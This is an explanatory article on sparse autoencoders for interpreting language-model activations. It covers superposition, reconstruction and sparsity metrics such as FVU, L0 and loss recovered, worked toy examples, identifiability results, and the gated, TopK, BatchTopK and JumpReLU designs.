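# Sparse autoencoder variants and the metrics used to rank them

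## What is a sparse autoencoder, and why is it hard to judge one?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the values computed inside a larger one, usually a language model. It represents those values as a combination of a few components from a large learned set, and researchers hope to interpret each component on its own. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations. Researchers have proposed well over a dozen designs since 2023 and rank them by numerical scores, but they disagree about whether a higher score means a more useful autoencoder.

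### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token. This list, called the activation, is a vector, or equivalently a point in a space with one dimension per entry. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) studies small open models, including Pythia-70M, whose activation between layers has 512 entries. Researchers often collect activations from the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. They also commonly collect them from the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a block inside each layer whose units, called neurons, each apply a simple nonlinear function to a single number.

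The obvious way to interpret such a network is to look at what makes each neuron fire. This works for some neurons in image models, such as those that respond to curves, but much less well in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a one-layer language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The problem is worse in the residual stream, because no operation there singles out individual coordinates, so there is little reason to expect each coordinate to have one meaning.

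The best-known explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more features than its activation has dimensions by giving each feature a direction and letting the directions overlap. A feature here is a property the network itself represents, such as "this text is in French". In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed this in tiny networks trained to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them in two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

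When features have overlapping directions, activating one makes the others look slightly active too. This interference is tolerable when features are rare, because two of them seldom appear on the same token, and a nonlinear function can filter out the small false signals. High-dimensional geometry also helps, because although a space of *n* dimensions has at most *n* directions at exact right angles to each other, the number of directions at *nearly* right angles grows exponentially with *n*.

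Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it, because they can arise without it. Two features can be at right angles and still both activate the same two neurons, if their directions are rotated 45 degrees away from the neuron axes. Bricken and colleagues give another example, in which a model has a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each predicting a different next token. The average prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for only one feature and about 0.7 if it fires for two, so training favours the mixed neuron. Some recent work, including a 2026 study, also finds MLP neurons easier to interpret than this history suggests. SAEs nonetheless grew out of the superposition hypothesis, which explains their design.

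### The basic design

If an activation is a sum of a few overlapping directions from a long list, then one might recover the list by searching for directions that rebuild many activations with only a few in use at a time. This is an old problem in signal processing, called sparse dictionary learning. An SAE tackles it with two matrices. In the standard form, as Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) write it in *SAEBench*, the encoder turns an activation $x$ into a list of coefficients $z$, and the decoder turns the coefficients back into an approximation $\hat{x}$:

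$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D z + b_D$$

ReLU replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the rest alone. Each entry of $z$ belongs to one latent, the basic unit of an SAE. A latent has an encoder direction (its row of $W_E$), which decides when it fires, and a decoder direction (its column of $W_D$), which it adds to the output in proportion to its coefficient. The vectors $b_E$ and $b_D$ are learned offsets. Training adjusts all of these to minimise

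$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much weight sparsity gets relative to accuracy.

Researchers would like to penalise the number of active latents, but that number changes in jumps, so its slope is zero almost everywhere and gradient descent has no slope to follow. The L1 penalty is a workable substitute, though it has side effects that several of the 2024 designs were meant to remove. It also usually requires the decoder columns to keep a length of one. Otherwise, training could halve the penalty by halving every coefficient and doubling every column, without changing the output or the number of active latents.

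The average number of latents active on a token is called L0, and a lower L0 means a sparser SAE. The total number of latents is called the width, which researchers choose before training. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on a 512-neuron layer with widths from 512 to 131,072, each on 8 billion activation vectors, and did most of their analysis at a width of 4,096.

SAEs use an encoder partly because, at that scale, it takes less computation than algorithms that search for the best coefficients for each activation separately. Bricken and colleagues also worried that a stronger algorithm might find structure that the language model itself cannot use, whereas an SAE's encoder is about as powerful as one of the model's own MLP layers. This argument is plausible, but the 2024 paper on gated autoencoders that discussed it left the empirical test open.

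An SAE can have dead latents, which never or almost never fire. Barez and colleagues put their share at 10 to 50% in a poorly tuned SAE, and it can be higher. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the work that introduced TopK autoencoders, up to 90% of latents died at large widths without countermeasures, while 7% died with them in an SAE of 16 million latents trained on GPT-4. In an SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet, roughly 12 million of the 34 million latents were alive. The 2023 remedy was to check for dead latents during training and redirect them toward activations that the SAE was reconstructing badly.

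The 2023 papers called these learned units "features". Many later authors call them "latents", because it is an open question whether a latent matches any feature of the model. The width is a setting, so it doesn't show how many features a model has. The Gemma Scope paper, which describes a public collection of SAEs, notes of its own release that 30 million latents would not establish that there are 30 million features.

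### Three directions in a plane

A small case shows the machinery at work. Take activations with two entries and an SAE with three latents, whose decoder directions are 120 degrees apart:

$$d_1 = (1,\ 0), \quad d_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \quad d_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

Shi and colleagues use this arrangement as a textbook example. Every pair of directions overlaps, with an inner product of −0.5. Any three directions in a plane include at least one pair that overlaps at least this much. We assume that the encoder uses the same three directions and that the offsets are zero.

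Suppose only the second feature is active, with strength 2. The activation is then $2d_2$, or (−1, 1.73). The encoder's inner products are −1, 2 and −1, and ReLU sets the two negative values to zero, so the coefficients are (0, 2, 0). The decoder returns $2d_2$, so the reconstruction is exact, with one active latent and an L1 norm of 2. Two dimensions can therefore represent three features without loss, as long as only one is active at a time.

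The three directions add up to zero, so adding the same amount to all three coefficients doesn't change the output, and (1, 3, 1) rebuilds the activation as perfectly as (0, 2, 0). Both have the same reconstruction error, but the L1 penalty is 2 for (0, 2, 0) and 5 for (1, 3, 1), so the penalty favors the first. If the network had actually been using (1, 3, 1), we couldn't have told that from the activation.

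Now suppose the first feature is active with strength 2 and the second with strength 1. The activation is (1.5, 0.87), and the inner products are 1.5, 0 and −1.5. Interference from the first feature cancels the second completely. The SAE encodes the activation as (1.5, 0, 0), which leaves a squared error of 0.75.

A wider SAE could repair this with a fourth latent that points along (1.5, 0.87). That latent can rebuild the activation exactly by itself, with a coefficient of 1.73, whereas the correct answer needs two latents and has an L1 norm of 3. This is worrying because the blended latent is better on sparsity and no worse on accuracy, yet it represents neither of the two actual features.

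### The missing ground truth

We could reach that last verdict only because we were given the example's features. Nobody has a list of a language model's features. Cunningham and colleagues presented their method as a search for "unknown, ground truth network features", and three years later those features are still unknown. An engineer can test an image classifier on labelled images, but has no labelled activations on which to test an SAE.

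Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number to measure the quality of an SAE, as test loss does for other machine learning models, but found nothing satisfactory. They first tried the total information needed to describe the autoencoder and the data together. This did not generally track how interpretable the latents seemed, and SAEs with hundreds of latents active per token could score better than much sparser ones. They relied instead on a combination of reading latents by hand, checking how often latents fired, measuring reconstruction error, and testing the method on toy models whose features they had chosen themselves.

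Most later work has relied on proxy metrics, measurable scores that stand in for the quality people care about. These are usually reconstruction and sparsity, which training also optimises. Karvonen and colleagues, whose SAEBench is now the standard public suite of evaluations, use an extreme case to show the weakness of this pair. An SAE of infinite width could give every possible activation its own latent, so it would have an L0 of 1 and perfect reconstruction but explain nothing. Adding the fourth latent in the plane was a small step towards this extreme.

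Suppose activations are sparse combinations of some true set of directions. Classical results show that dictionary learning can recover those directions, up to reordering and rescaling, if they overlap little enough. But Barez and colleagues think that high overlap is probably unavoidable in large language models, and it would allow quite different sparse combinations to produce the same activation. The definition of a feature is also unclear. Elhage and colleagues considered three: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They used the third tentatively and conceded that it was slightly circular.

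An SAE can be good in several ways. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) distinguish four: whether the method recovers the true structure, whether a description of a latent predicts its behaviour, whether the model's own computation uses what the latent stands for, and whether the latent helps with a practical task. An SAE can do well on one and badly on another. Researchers can check the first directly only in synthetic data, where they plant the features themselves.

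### The main designs, 2023 to 2026

With no agreed test of success, there has been little to stop designs from multiplying. Barez and colleagues observe that new ones appear faster than researchers can properly study and replicate the old ones. These are the names that matter most, in rough order of appearance:

- September and October 2023: the ReLU autoencoder with an L1 penalty, in the two papers by Cunningham and colleagues and Bricken and colleagues.
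- 2024: the gated autoencoder, which separates whether a latent fires from how strongly.
- 2024: TopK, which fixes the number of active latents per token.
- 2024: JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own learned threshold.
- 2024: the transcoder, which predicts a layer's output from its input.
- October 2024: the crosscoder, whose latents several layers or models share, from Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*.
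- December 2024: BatchTopK, which spreads a budget of active latents over a whole batch of tokens.
- March 2025: the Matryoshka autoencoder, which nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones.
- 2025: the cross-layer transcoder, which predicts the outputs of several later layers at once.
- October 2025: *AbsTopK* (2025), which allows a latent to take negative as well as positive values.
- 2025: Gemma Scope 2, a public collection for Google's Gemma 3 models that merges two earlier lines by training JumpReLU autoencoders with a Matryoshka loss, as *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) describes.
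- April 2026: masked regularisation, a change to training aimed at robustness, from *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026).
- May 2026: SoftSAE, which estimates how many latents each input needs, from Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026), in *SoftSAE*.
- 2026: AdaptiveK, which also varies the number of latents by input, and Group Bias Adaptation, which targets how often latents fire.

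## What do reconstruction error, sparsity and loss recovered measure?

Karvonen and colleagues observe that papers introducing a new SAE design usually lead with a plot of how accurately the SAE reconstructs activations at each level of sparsity. Sparsity is easy to count, but accuracy has several definitions, and an SAE can look excellent on one and mediocre on another.

### Reconstruction error and L0

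The most direct measure of accuracy is the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared distance between an activation $x$ and its reconstruction $\hat{x}$:

$$\mathrm{MSE} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2$$

This number depends on the length of the activations, which can vary by orders of magnitude between parts of the same model, according to Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*. To remove the scale, researchers divide by the error of a trivial method that always outputs the average activation $\bar{x}$. The result is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), and one minus it is the explained variance:

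$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert_2^2}, \qquad \text{explained variance} = 1 - \mathrm{FVU}$$

FVU is 0 when the SAE reconstructs activations perfectly and 1 when it does no better than the constant. In the plane example, the three-latent SAE left a squared error of 0.75 on an activation whose squared length was 3, so the ratio for that token is 0.25 if the average activation is zero.

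Some papers call the same ratio normalised MSE, but their numbers may not be comparable. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) centre every activation and scale it to length one before computing any error, so a long activation counts no more than a short one.

Sparsity has a simpler formula. If $\lVert z \rVert_0$ is the number of non-zero coefficients on a token, then

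$$L_0 = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert z \rVert_0$$

A coefficient of 0.001 adds as much to L0 as a coefficient of 10. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) points out that this makes L0 sensitive to noise, because standard SAEs have a fair number of latents that fire very weakly. Average L0 can also hide a wide spread across tokens. In one SAE from *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024), some tokens activated a single latent and others more than 80.

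### The effect on the model's predictions

FVU treats errors in all directions alike, but later layers may depend heavily on some directions and hardly at all on others. To find out whether the errors matter, researchers run the language model with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the activation and see how its predictions change. The usual measure is cross-entropy loss, the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the normal loss and $H_{\text{SAE}}$ the loss with the reconstruction, the rise in loss is

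$$\Delta H = H_{\text{SAE}} - H_{\text{orig}}$$

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole prediction, including the probabilities of tokens that did not come next. If $p(v)$ is the original model's probability for token $v$ and $q(v)$ the probability after the replacement, then at each position

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, q) = \sum_v p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

Suppose the original model gives the correct token a probability of 0.5 and two wrong ones 0.4 and 0.1. With the SAE in place, the correct token stays at 0.5 but the two wrong ones swap probabilities. The loss on this token doesn't change, while the KL divergence is about 0.42 nats. KL divergence is also never negative, whereas the change in loss can be, if a reconstruction error happens to improve the predictions.

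FVU and the rise in loss are often correlated. Gao and colleagues found that when they held L0 fixed and changed only the width, both the KL divergence and the rise in loss followed a smooth power law in the MSE. The correlation is weaker across different designs. On Gemma 2 2B, Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK had lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU at every sparsity they tried, but it had a smaller rise in loss only at the sparsest setting, 16 active latents.

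Reconstruction error is also a weaker guide to the rise in loss when comparing SAEs trained at different locations in the model. Lieberum and colleagues report roughly similar FVU for residual-stream, MLP and attention SAEs, but a consistently larger rise in loss for the residual stream. They suggest this is because each MLP or attention block adds only a small part of the residual stream, so even a large error in one block's output is a small error in what later layers receive.

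### Loss recovered

A rise of 0.2 nats is hard to judge on its own. Loss recovered, which Bricken and colleagues used in 2023, turns it into a percentage by comparing it with the damage from deleting the activation altogether. If $H_0$ is the loss when zeros replace the activation, then

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H_0 - H_{\text{SAE}}}{H_0 - H_{\text{orig}}} = 1 - \frac{\Delta H}{H_0 - H_{\text{orig}}}$$

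If a model's loss is 3.0 normally, 12.0 with the activation deleted, and 3.2 with the SAE's reconstruction in its place, the SAE recovers 8.8 of the 9.0 nats that deletion adds, or about 98%. The score is this high mostly because deletion raises the loss so much. If deletion raised the loss only to 4.0, the same SAE with the same errors would score 80%.

A model can lose a lot of capability even when loss recovered is 98%. Loss falls slowly as training computation increases, so a small rise in loss can be equivalent to a large cut in computation. In 2024, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured this on GPT-4 with their largest SAE, which had 16 million latents. The SAE scored 98.2% on loss recovered, but inserting its reconstruction raised GPT-4's loss to that of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's computation. This comparison requires a family of similar models trained with different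 amounts of computation, and it doesn't show which abilities suffered, but it gives a much better sense of the damage than the loss recovered score does.

Results from Rajamanoharan and colleagues show how much the percentage of loss recovered depends on how far deletion raises the loss. All four SAEs below are ReLU autoencoders with 196,608 latents, trained on Gemma-7B, whose normal loss was 2.543 nats.

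| Location | L0 | Loss with SAE | Loss after deletion | Rise in loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, layer 13 | 29.5 | 2.901 | 30.359 | 0.358 | 98.7% |
| MLP output, layer 13 | 29.4 | 2.560 | 2.588 | 0.018 | 61.2% |
| MLP output, layer 6 | 0.2 | 2.677 | 2.776 | 0.135 | 42.3% |
| Attention output, layer 27 | 0.0 | 2.429 | 3.082 | −0.114 | 121.0% |

At layer 13, the residual-stream SAE does about 20 times as much damage to the model's predictions as the MLP SAE, yet scores far higher on loss recovered. The MLP SAE at layer 6 scores 42% with an L0 of 0.2, which means that it outputs only its constant offset on at least four in five tokens. The attention SAE hardly ever activates a latent and scores 121%. The researchers traced this score to a mismatch between their text and Gemma's training data. On their text, replacing this attention output with its average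 improved the model's predictions.

Near the top of the scale, large differences in loss also produce only small differences in score. A gated SAE at the same place in the residual stream, with a similar L0 of 31.8, scored 99.6%, less than one point above the ReLU SAE's 98.7%, but it raised the loss by 0.11 nats instead of 0.36. Lieberum and colleagues avoid both problems by using the plain rise in loss as their main measure. SAEBench kept the version based on deletion.

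### Drawing the sparsity-fidelity frontier

None of these accuracy scores means much without L0, because an SAE can usually reduce its error by using more latents. Researchers therefore train several SAEs with the same design and width but different sparsity penalties $\lambda$ (or, for TopK, different numbers of allowed latents), then plot each SAE's accuracy against its L0. The best points form the sparsity-fidelity frontier. *Jumping Ahead* (2024), which introduced JumpReLU SAEs, plots one such curve for each design. For Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues computed every point from 2,048 passages of 1,024 tokens each.

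If one SAE has an FVU of 0.20 at an L0 of 40 and another has 0.15 at an L0 of 80, we can't tell which design is better, because the first might have reached 0.12 at an L0 of 80. This problem arises in practice because only some designs let researchers set L0 directly. Bussmann and colleagues complain that earlier work on JumpReLU picked the SAEs closest to a target L0 and so compared SAEs with clearly different sparsity. Gao and colleagues instead estimated the missing values by interpolating between trained SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues recommend training SAEs at several values of L0 between 20 and 200, alongside baselines trained in the same way, because the ranking of designs can change with L0.

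SAEs should also be compared at the same width, for a similar reason. With 32 active latents, the choice of which latents to use can carry about 266 bits of information in an SAE of width 4,096, and about 426 bits at width 131,072. The wider SAE can therefore describe the activation much more precisely at the same L0. Gao and colleagues accordingly say that comparing MSE across widths is "not a fair comparison". Researchers sometimes use different widths on purpose. For example, Rajamanoharan and colleagues gave their ReLU baselines 50% more latents than their gated SAEs to make up for the extra computation that gated training needs.

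Even at matched L0 and width, an SAE's position on the frontier depends on both the quality of its dictionary of decoder directions and how well its encoder picks from that dictionary. Rajamanoharan and colleagues separated these factors by replacing the trained encoders with a stronger search algorithm for choosing the coefficients. When this algorithm could use only 10 latents per token, dictionaries trained at an L0 of about 100 did better than those trained at about 10. An SAE trained at an L0 of about 10 therefore may not have the best dictionary for that sparsity.

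### One latent for every activation

A more basic problem with the frontier is that an SAE could reach the best possible point on it without explaining anything. Karvonen and colleagues imagine an infinitely wide SAE that does this by giving every activation its own latent. Gao and colleagues make the same point in a footnote and add that, at infinite width, their TopK SAE would be optimal before any training.

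Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, gives the argument a more rigorous form. Suppose an SAE rebuilds an activation, after subtracting the offset, as $z_1 w_1 + z_2 w_2$, where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are different directions of length one. Add a latent that points straight along this sum. It can produce the same reconstruction alone, with a coefficient equal to the length of the sum, and

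$$\lVert z_1 w_1 + z_2 w_2 \rVert_2 < z_1 + z_2$$

because the straight line between two points is shorter than a detour. The error stays the same, L0 drops from 2 to 1, and the L1 penalty falls. The fourth latent in the plane example did exactly this when it replaced a penalty of 3 with one of 1.73. With enough width, the same step works for every activation, so a dictionary with one latent per activation is a global optimum of the training objective.

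Activations that lie on the same ray from the offset can share a latent, since only the coefficient has to change. Dorrell trained a 30-latent dictionary on points arranged as a cross in two dimensions, and only four latents ever fired, one for each arm.

No real SAE is close to this extreme. In 512 dimensions, an SAE would need more than $10^{150}$ latents to have one within 30 degrees of every direction, and reconstructing an activation from a single latent 30 degrees away would still miss a quarter of the activation's squared length. Real activations don't fill the space evenly, so covering them would take fewer latents. But the incentive to add a blended latent exists at any width, and neither L0 nor reconstruction error penalizes blended latents.

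### Do sparsity and accuracy force the right answer?

The extreme case is arguably irrelevant, because if a model's activations really are sums of a few features, a wrong decomposition at a sensible width should need more latents or leave more error. Some good mathematics supports this argument.

The *spark* of a dictionary $D$ is the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent, meaning that some combination of them cancels to zero. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) cites the classical result that if $D$ is known, reconstruction is perfect and the spark exceeds $2m$, an activation has at most one representation with $m$ or fewer active latents. The difference between two such representations would be a combination of at most $2m$ directions that cancels to zero, which is impossible when the spark exceeds $2m$. Random directions in 512 dimensions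 almost always have a spark of 513, so the result covers up to 256 active latents, more than most SAEs use.

The trouble is that real reconstructions have errors and nobody knows the dictionary in advance. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove a result for this harder case. Two SAEs with the same width and number of active latents will learn nearly the same latents, up to order and sign, if several conditions hold:

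- Reconstruction error is very low on almost every activation.
- The latents active on any two tokens, taken together, point in clearly different directions. Formally, $\lVert Dz \rVert^2$ must stay close to $\lVert z \rVert^2$ for every combination $z$ of those latents.
- Latents occur in varied combinations and at varied strengths, and no two of them always fire together.
- The encoder is flexible enough to find the right coefficients.

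The encoder condition fails even in two dimensions. The only representation of the activation (1.5, 0.87) with at most two active latents and no negative coefficients is (2, 1, 0), but the ReLU encoder returned (1.5, 0, 0). The theorem also concerns only whether SAEs agree with each other. To conclude that they have found the model's features, one has to assume that those features form a code of the same width and sparsity and meet the same conditions.

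Low reconstruction error and high sparsity might not show that an SAE has found the true features, because the true code need not be the sparsest one. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two features that point in opposite directions, at strengths 1.0 and 0.8. They partly cancel, and the SAE represents what remains with one latent at 0.2. The reconstruction is perfect and uses fewer latents than the true code, so the SAE scores well on both metrics with the wrong code.

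Cui and colleagues prove that an SAE recovers the true features if these are so rare that hardly any two ever occur together, and if all feature directions are at least a right angle apart. At most 1,024 directions in 512 dimensions can satisfy the second condition, whereas superposition is supposed to allow far more. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves a more general result that allows many more features than dimensions, but it also requires a limit on how many features each activation contains.

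The best-scoring dictionary also depends on how features occur together. Dorrell shows that sparse, independent features are stable under the training objective, but a feature like "labrador", which appears only when "dog" does, is not. If a model represents both, the best-scoring dictionary will represent them differently from the model.

Nelson and colleagues tested their theory by training SAEs repeatedly from different random starts. On artificial data made from 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, an SAE with a stronger, multi-step encoder was both accurate and reproducible. Its error fell to 0.001, and the sets of latents active in different runs overlapped almost completely, with a score of 0.997 out of 1. On activations from the language model Pythia-160M, with 40 active latents per token, the most accurate SAE was not the most reproducible. The multi-step version again had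 the lowest error, 0.148, but its overlap was only 0.375, while an AbsTopK SAE with an error of 0.177 reached 0.631. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of training the multi-step encoder, which may be right.

The defence also depends on choosing the right L0. In an artificial test where 11 features were active on average, *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) limited SAEs to five active latents at a time. An SAE whose latents mixed features together had a squared error of 2.73, against 4.88 for one built from the true features. The sparsity-fidelity curve, which Karvonen and colleagues consider necessary but not sufficient for evaluating SAEs, can therefore rank a correct SAE below an incorrect one when L0 is too low.

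## What did gated, TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders change?

The gated, TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU designs of 2024 kept the encoder and decoder of the 2023 autoencoder but changed the step in between, which determines which latents fire and how strongly. The goal was better reconstruction at the same L0, and the starting point was a known defect of the L1 penalty.

### How the L1 penalty shrinks latents

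Take one latent whose decoder direction has length one, and an activation that equals $a$ times that direction once we subtract the offset. If the latent's coefficient is $h$, the loss on this activation is

$$(a - h)^2 + \lambda h$$

The slope with respect to $h$ is $-2(a-h) + \lambda$, which is zero at

$$h = a - \frac{\lambda}{2}$$

as long as $a$ is larger than $\lambda/2$. Below that, the best coefficient is zero. With $\lambda = 1$ and $a = 2$, the best coefficient is 1.5, with a loss of 1.75, while the accurate coefficient of 2 has a loss of 2. One latent is active either way, so the penalty reduces accuracy without making the code any sparser. Researchers call this effect shrinkage.

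Weak latents lose the largest share of their strength. At $\lambda = 1$, a strength of 10 becomes 9.5, a loss of 5%, while a strength of 0.6 becomes 0.1, a loss of 83%. Overlapping directions can make shrinkage worse. In the earlier plane example, where the two active features had strengths 2 and 1, minimising the loss over both coefficients at $\lambda = 1$ gives 1 and 0, so each coefficient falls by $\lambda$ instead of $\lambda/2$.

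Shrinkage also shows up in SAEs trained on language models. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues), the conference version of the gated paper, measures it with a ratio that is 1 when reconstructions have no bias in length and below 1 when they are systematically too short. For ReLU SAEs on GELU-1L, a one-layer language model, the ratio was below 1 and fell as $\lambda$ rose. Gao and colleagues kept each SAE's decoder and choice of active latents fixed, then searched for the coefficients that minimised the error. The coefficients tended to increase in ReLU SAEs, as they should if the penalty had made them too small, but showed no such tendency in TopK SAEs.

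Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried scaling the coefficients back up after training, by freezing the directions of a trained ReLU SAE and learning a new scale and shift for each latent. This removed the shrinkage but gave only a small part of the gated SAE's advantage in loss recovered. Most of the advantage therefore seems to come from better encoder and decoder directions, which suggests that the L1 penalty also distorts the directions an SAE learns.

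ReLU encoders have a second problem, which *Jumping Ahead* illustrates with a toy model. Suppose a latent's pre-activation (the encoder's output before the nonlinearity) is 2 when its feature is present and anywhere from −1 to 0.4 when the feature is absent. ReLU removes the negative values but keeps the small positive ones, and these false positives raise L0. Lowering the encoder's offset by 0.4 would remove them, but it would also reduce the correct value of 2 to 1.6. The encoder needs a threshold that removes small values and leaves large ones unchanged, and all four designs supply one in some form.

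### Gated SAEs

A gated SAE computes two numbers for each latent. One determines whether the latent fires, and the other how strongly:

$$g = W_g(x - b_D) + b_g, \qquad m = W_m(x - b_D) + b_m$$

$$z_i = \begin{cases} \mathrm{ReLU}(m_i) & \text{if } g_i > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Because only the sign of $g_i$ affects the output, a small change in $g_i$ usually changes nothing, and gradient descent gets no information about how to improve the gate. Rajamanoharan and colleagues worked around this with a loss that has three terms:

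$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}(z) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathrm{ReLU}(g) \rVert_1 + \lVert x - \hat{x}_{\text{frozen}}(\mathrm{ReLU}(g)) \rVert_2^2$$

The first term is the usual reconstruction error. The second applies the L1 penalty to the gate values, not to the coefficients. Alone, this penalty would push every gate shut, so the third term requires the gate values to reconstruct the activation too. It uses a frozen copy of the decoder, so it trains the gate without changing the decoder. The gate values still shrink, but this does little harm because they never reach the output. When the researchers let the third term change the decoder as well, results got worse, which supports their idea of confining the penalty to as few parameters as possible.

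A second full encoder matrix would make the SAE 50% larger. Gated SAEs avoid this by making each row of $W_m$ a rescaled copy of the matching row of $W_g$, which adds only two parameters per latent. SAEs with fully separate encoders did slightly worse, despite their greater flexibility.

Sharing the directions also simplifies the encoder. If $s_i$ is the scale for latent $i$, its gate opens exactly when $m_i$ exceeds

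$$\theta_i = b_{m,i} - s_i\, b_{g,i}$$

When this threshold is positive, the encoder outputs $m_i$ unchanged if $m_i$ is above the threshold and zero if it is below. This function is called JumpReLU, and the later design is named after it.

### TopK and BatchTopK

TopK dispenses with the penalty. Gao and colleagues adapted a 2013 design by Makhzani and Frey, which keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations on each token and sets the rest to zero:

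$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_E(x - b_D)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2$$

There is nothing to shrink the coefficients, and L0 is simply $k$. But only the selected latents receive a gradient from this loss, so a latent that never reaches the top $k$ never gets a chance to improve. To revive such latents, the researchers added an auxiliary loss, called AuxK, which works as follows:

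1. Flag a latent as dead if it has not fired for 10 million tokens.
2. Compute the error that the SAE leaves on the current token, $e = x - \hat{x}$.
3. Take the dead latents with the largest pre-activations, typically 512 of them, and use them to produce an estimate $\hat{e}$ of that error.
4. Add $\lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert_2^2$ to the loss, with a weight of about 1/32.

This method trains dead latents to represent what the other latents miss and adds about 10% to the computation. Starting each encoder direction parallel to its decoder direction also reduced the number of dead latents and substantially lowered the error.

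TopK SAEs partly overfit to their value of $k$. After training, allowing slightly more than $k$ active latents reduced the reconstruction error, but allowing many more increased it. Adding a second reconstruction loss with $4k$ active latents, weighted one-eighth as much as the main loss, fixed this but made reconstruction at $k$ slightly worse.

A bigger limitation is that every token gets the same number of latents, which Gao and colleagues called "likely suboptimal". BatchTopK, from Bussmann and colleagues, instead keeps the $n \times k$ largest pre-activations across a batch of $n$ tokens. Each token still uses $k$ latents on average, but can use more or fewer. Many of the tokens with very few active latents were the marker at the start of each text, whose activation carries little information.

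If BatchTopK kept selecting latents across a whole batch after training, a token's code would depend on which other tokens are in its batch. The trained SAE therefore uses a fixed threshold, calculated by taking the smallest positive coefficient in each of many batches and averaging these values. This makes it a JumpReLU SAE with one threshold for all latents.

### JumpReLU and its approximate gradient

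The JumpReLU SAE gives each latent its own threshold $\theta_i$ and learns it during training. If $u_i$ is the pre-activation, then

$$z_i = \begin{cases} u_i & \text{if } u_i > \theta_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_0$$

The penalty now counts active latents directly, so it doesn't shrink their activations. But the loss on a given token changes only in jumps as a threshold moves, a problem the 2023 designs used L1 to avoid.

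*Jumping Ahead* solves this by looking at the average loss over all tokens, which does change smoothly. Raising a threshold a little switches the latent off on the few tokens whose pre-activations lay just above it. Each of those tokens saves $\lambda$ in penalty but increases the squared error by some amount $I_i$. The slope of the average loss is

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta_i} = \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[I_i \mid u_i = \theta_i\big] - \lambda\Big)\, p_i(\theta_i), \qquad I_i = 2\theta_i\, d_i \cdot (x - \hat{x})$$

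where $d_i$ is the latent's decoder direction and $p_i(\theta_i)$ measures how common pre-activations near the threshold are. (The formula for $I_i$ treats a latent exactly at its threshold as half on.)

Suppose the latent alone accounts for its part of the activation, so that switching it off at strength $\theta_i$ adds $\theta_i^2$ to the error. If $\lambda = 1$ and the threshold is 0.5, switching the latent off at the threshold lowers the sparsity penalty by 1 and raises the error by only 0.25, so training raises the threshold. The threshold stops rising at 1, where the two changes are equal in size.

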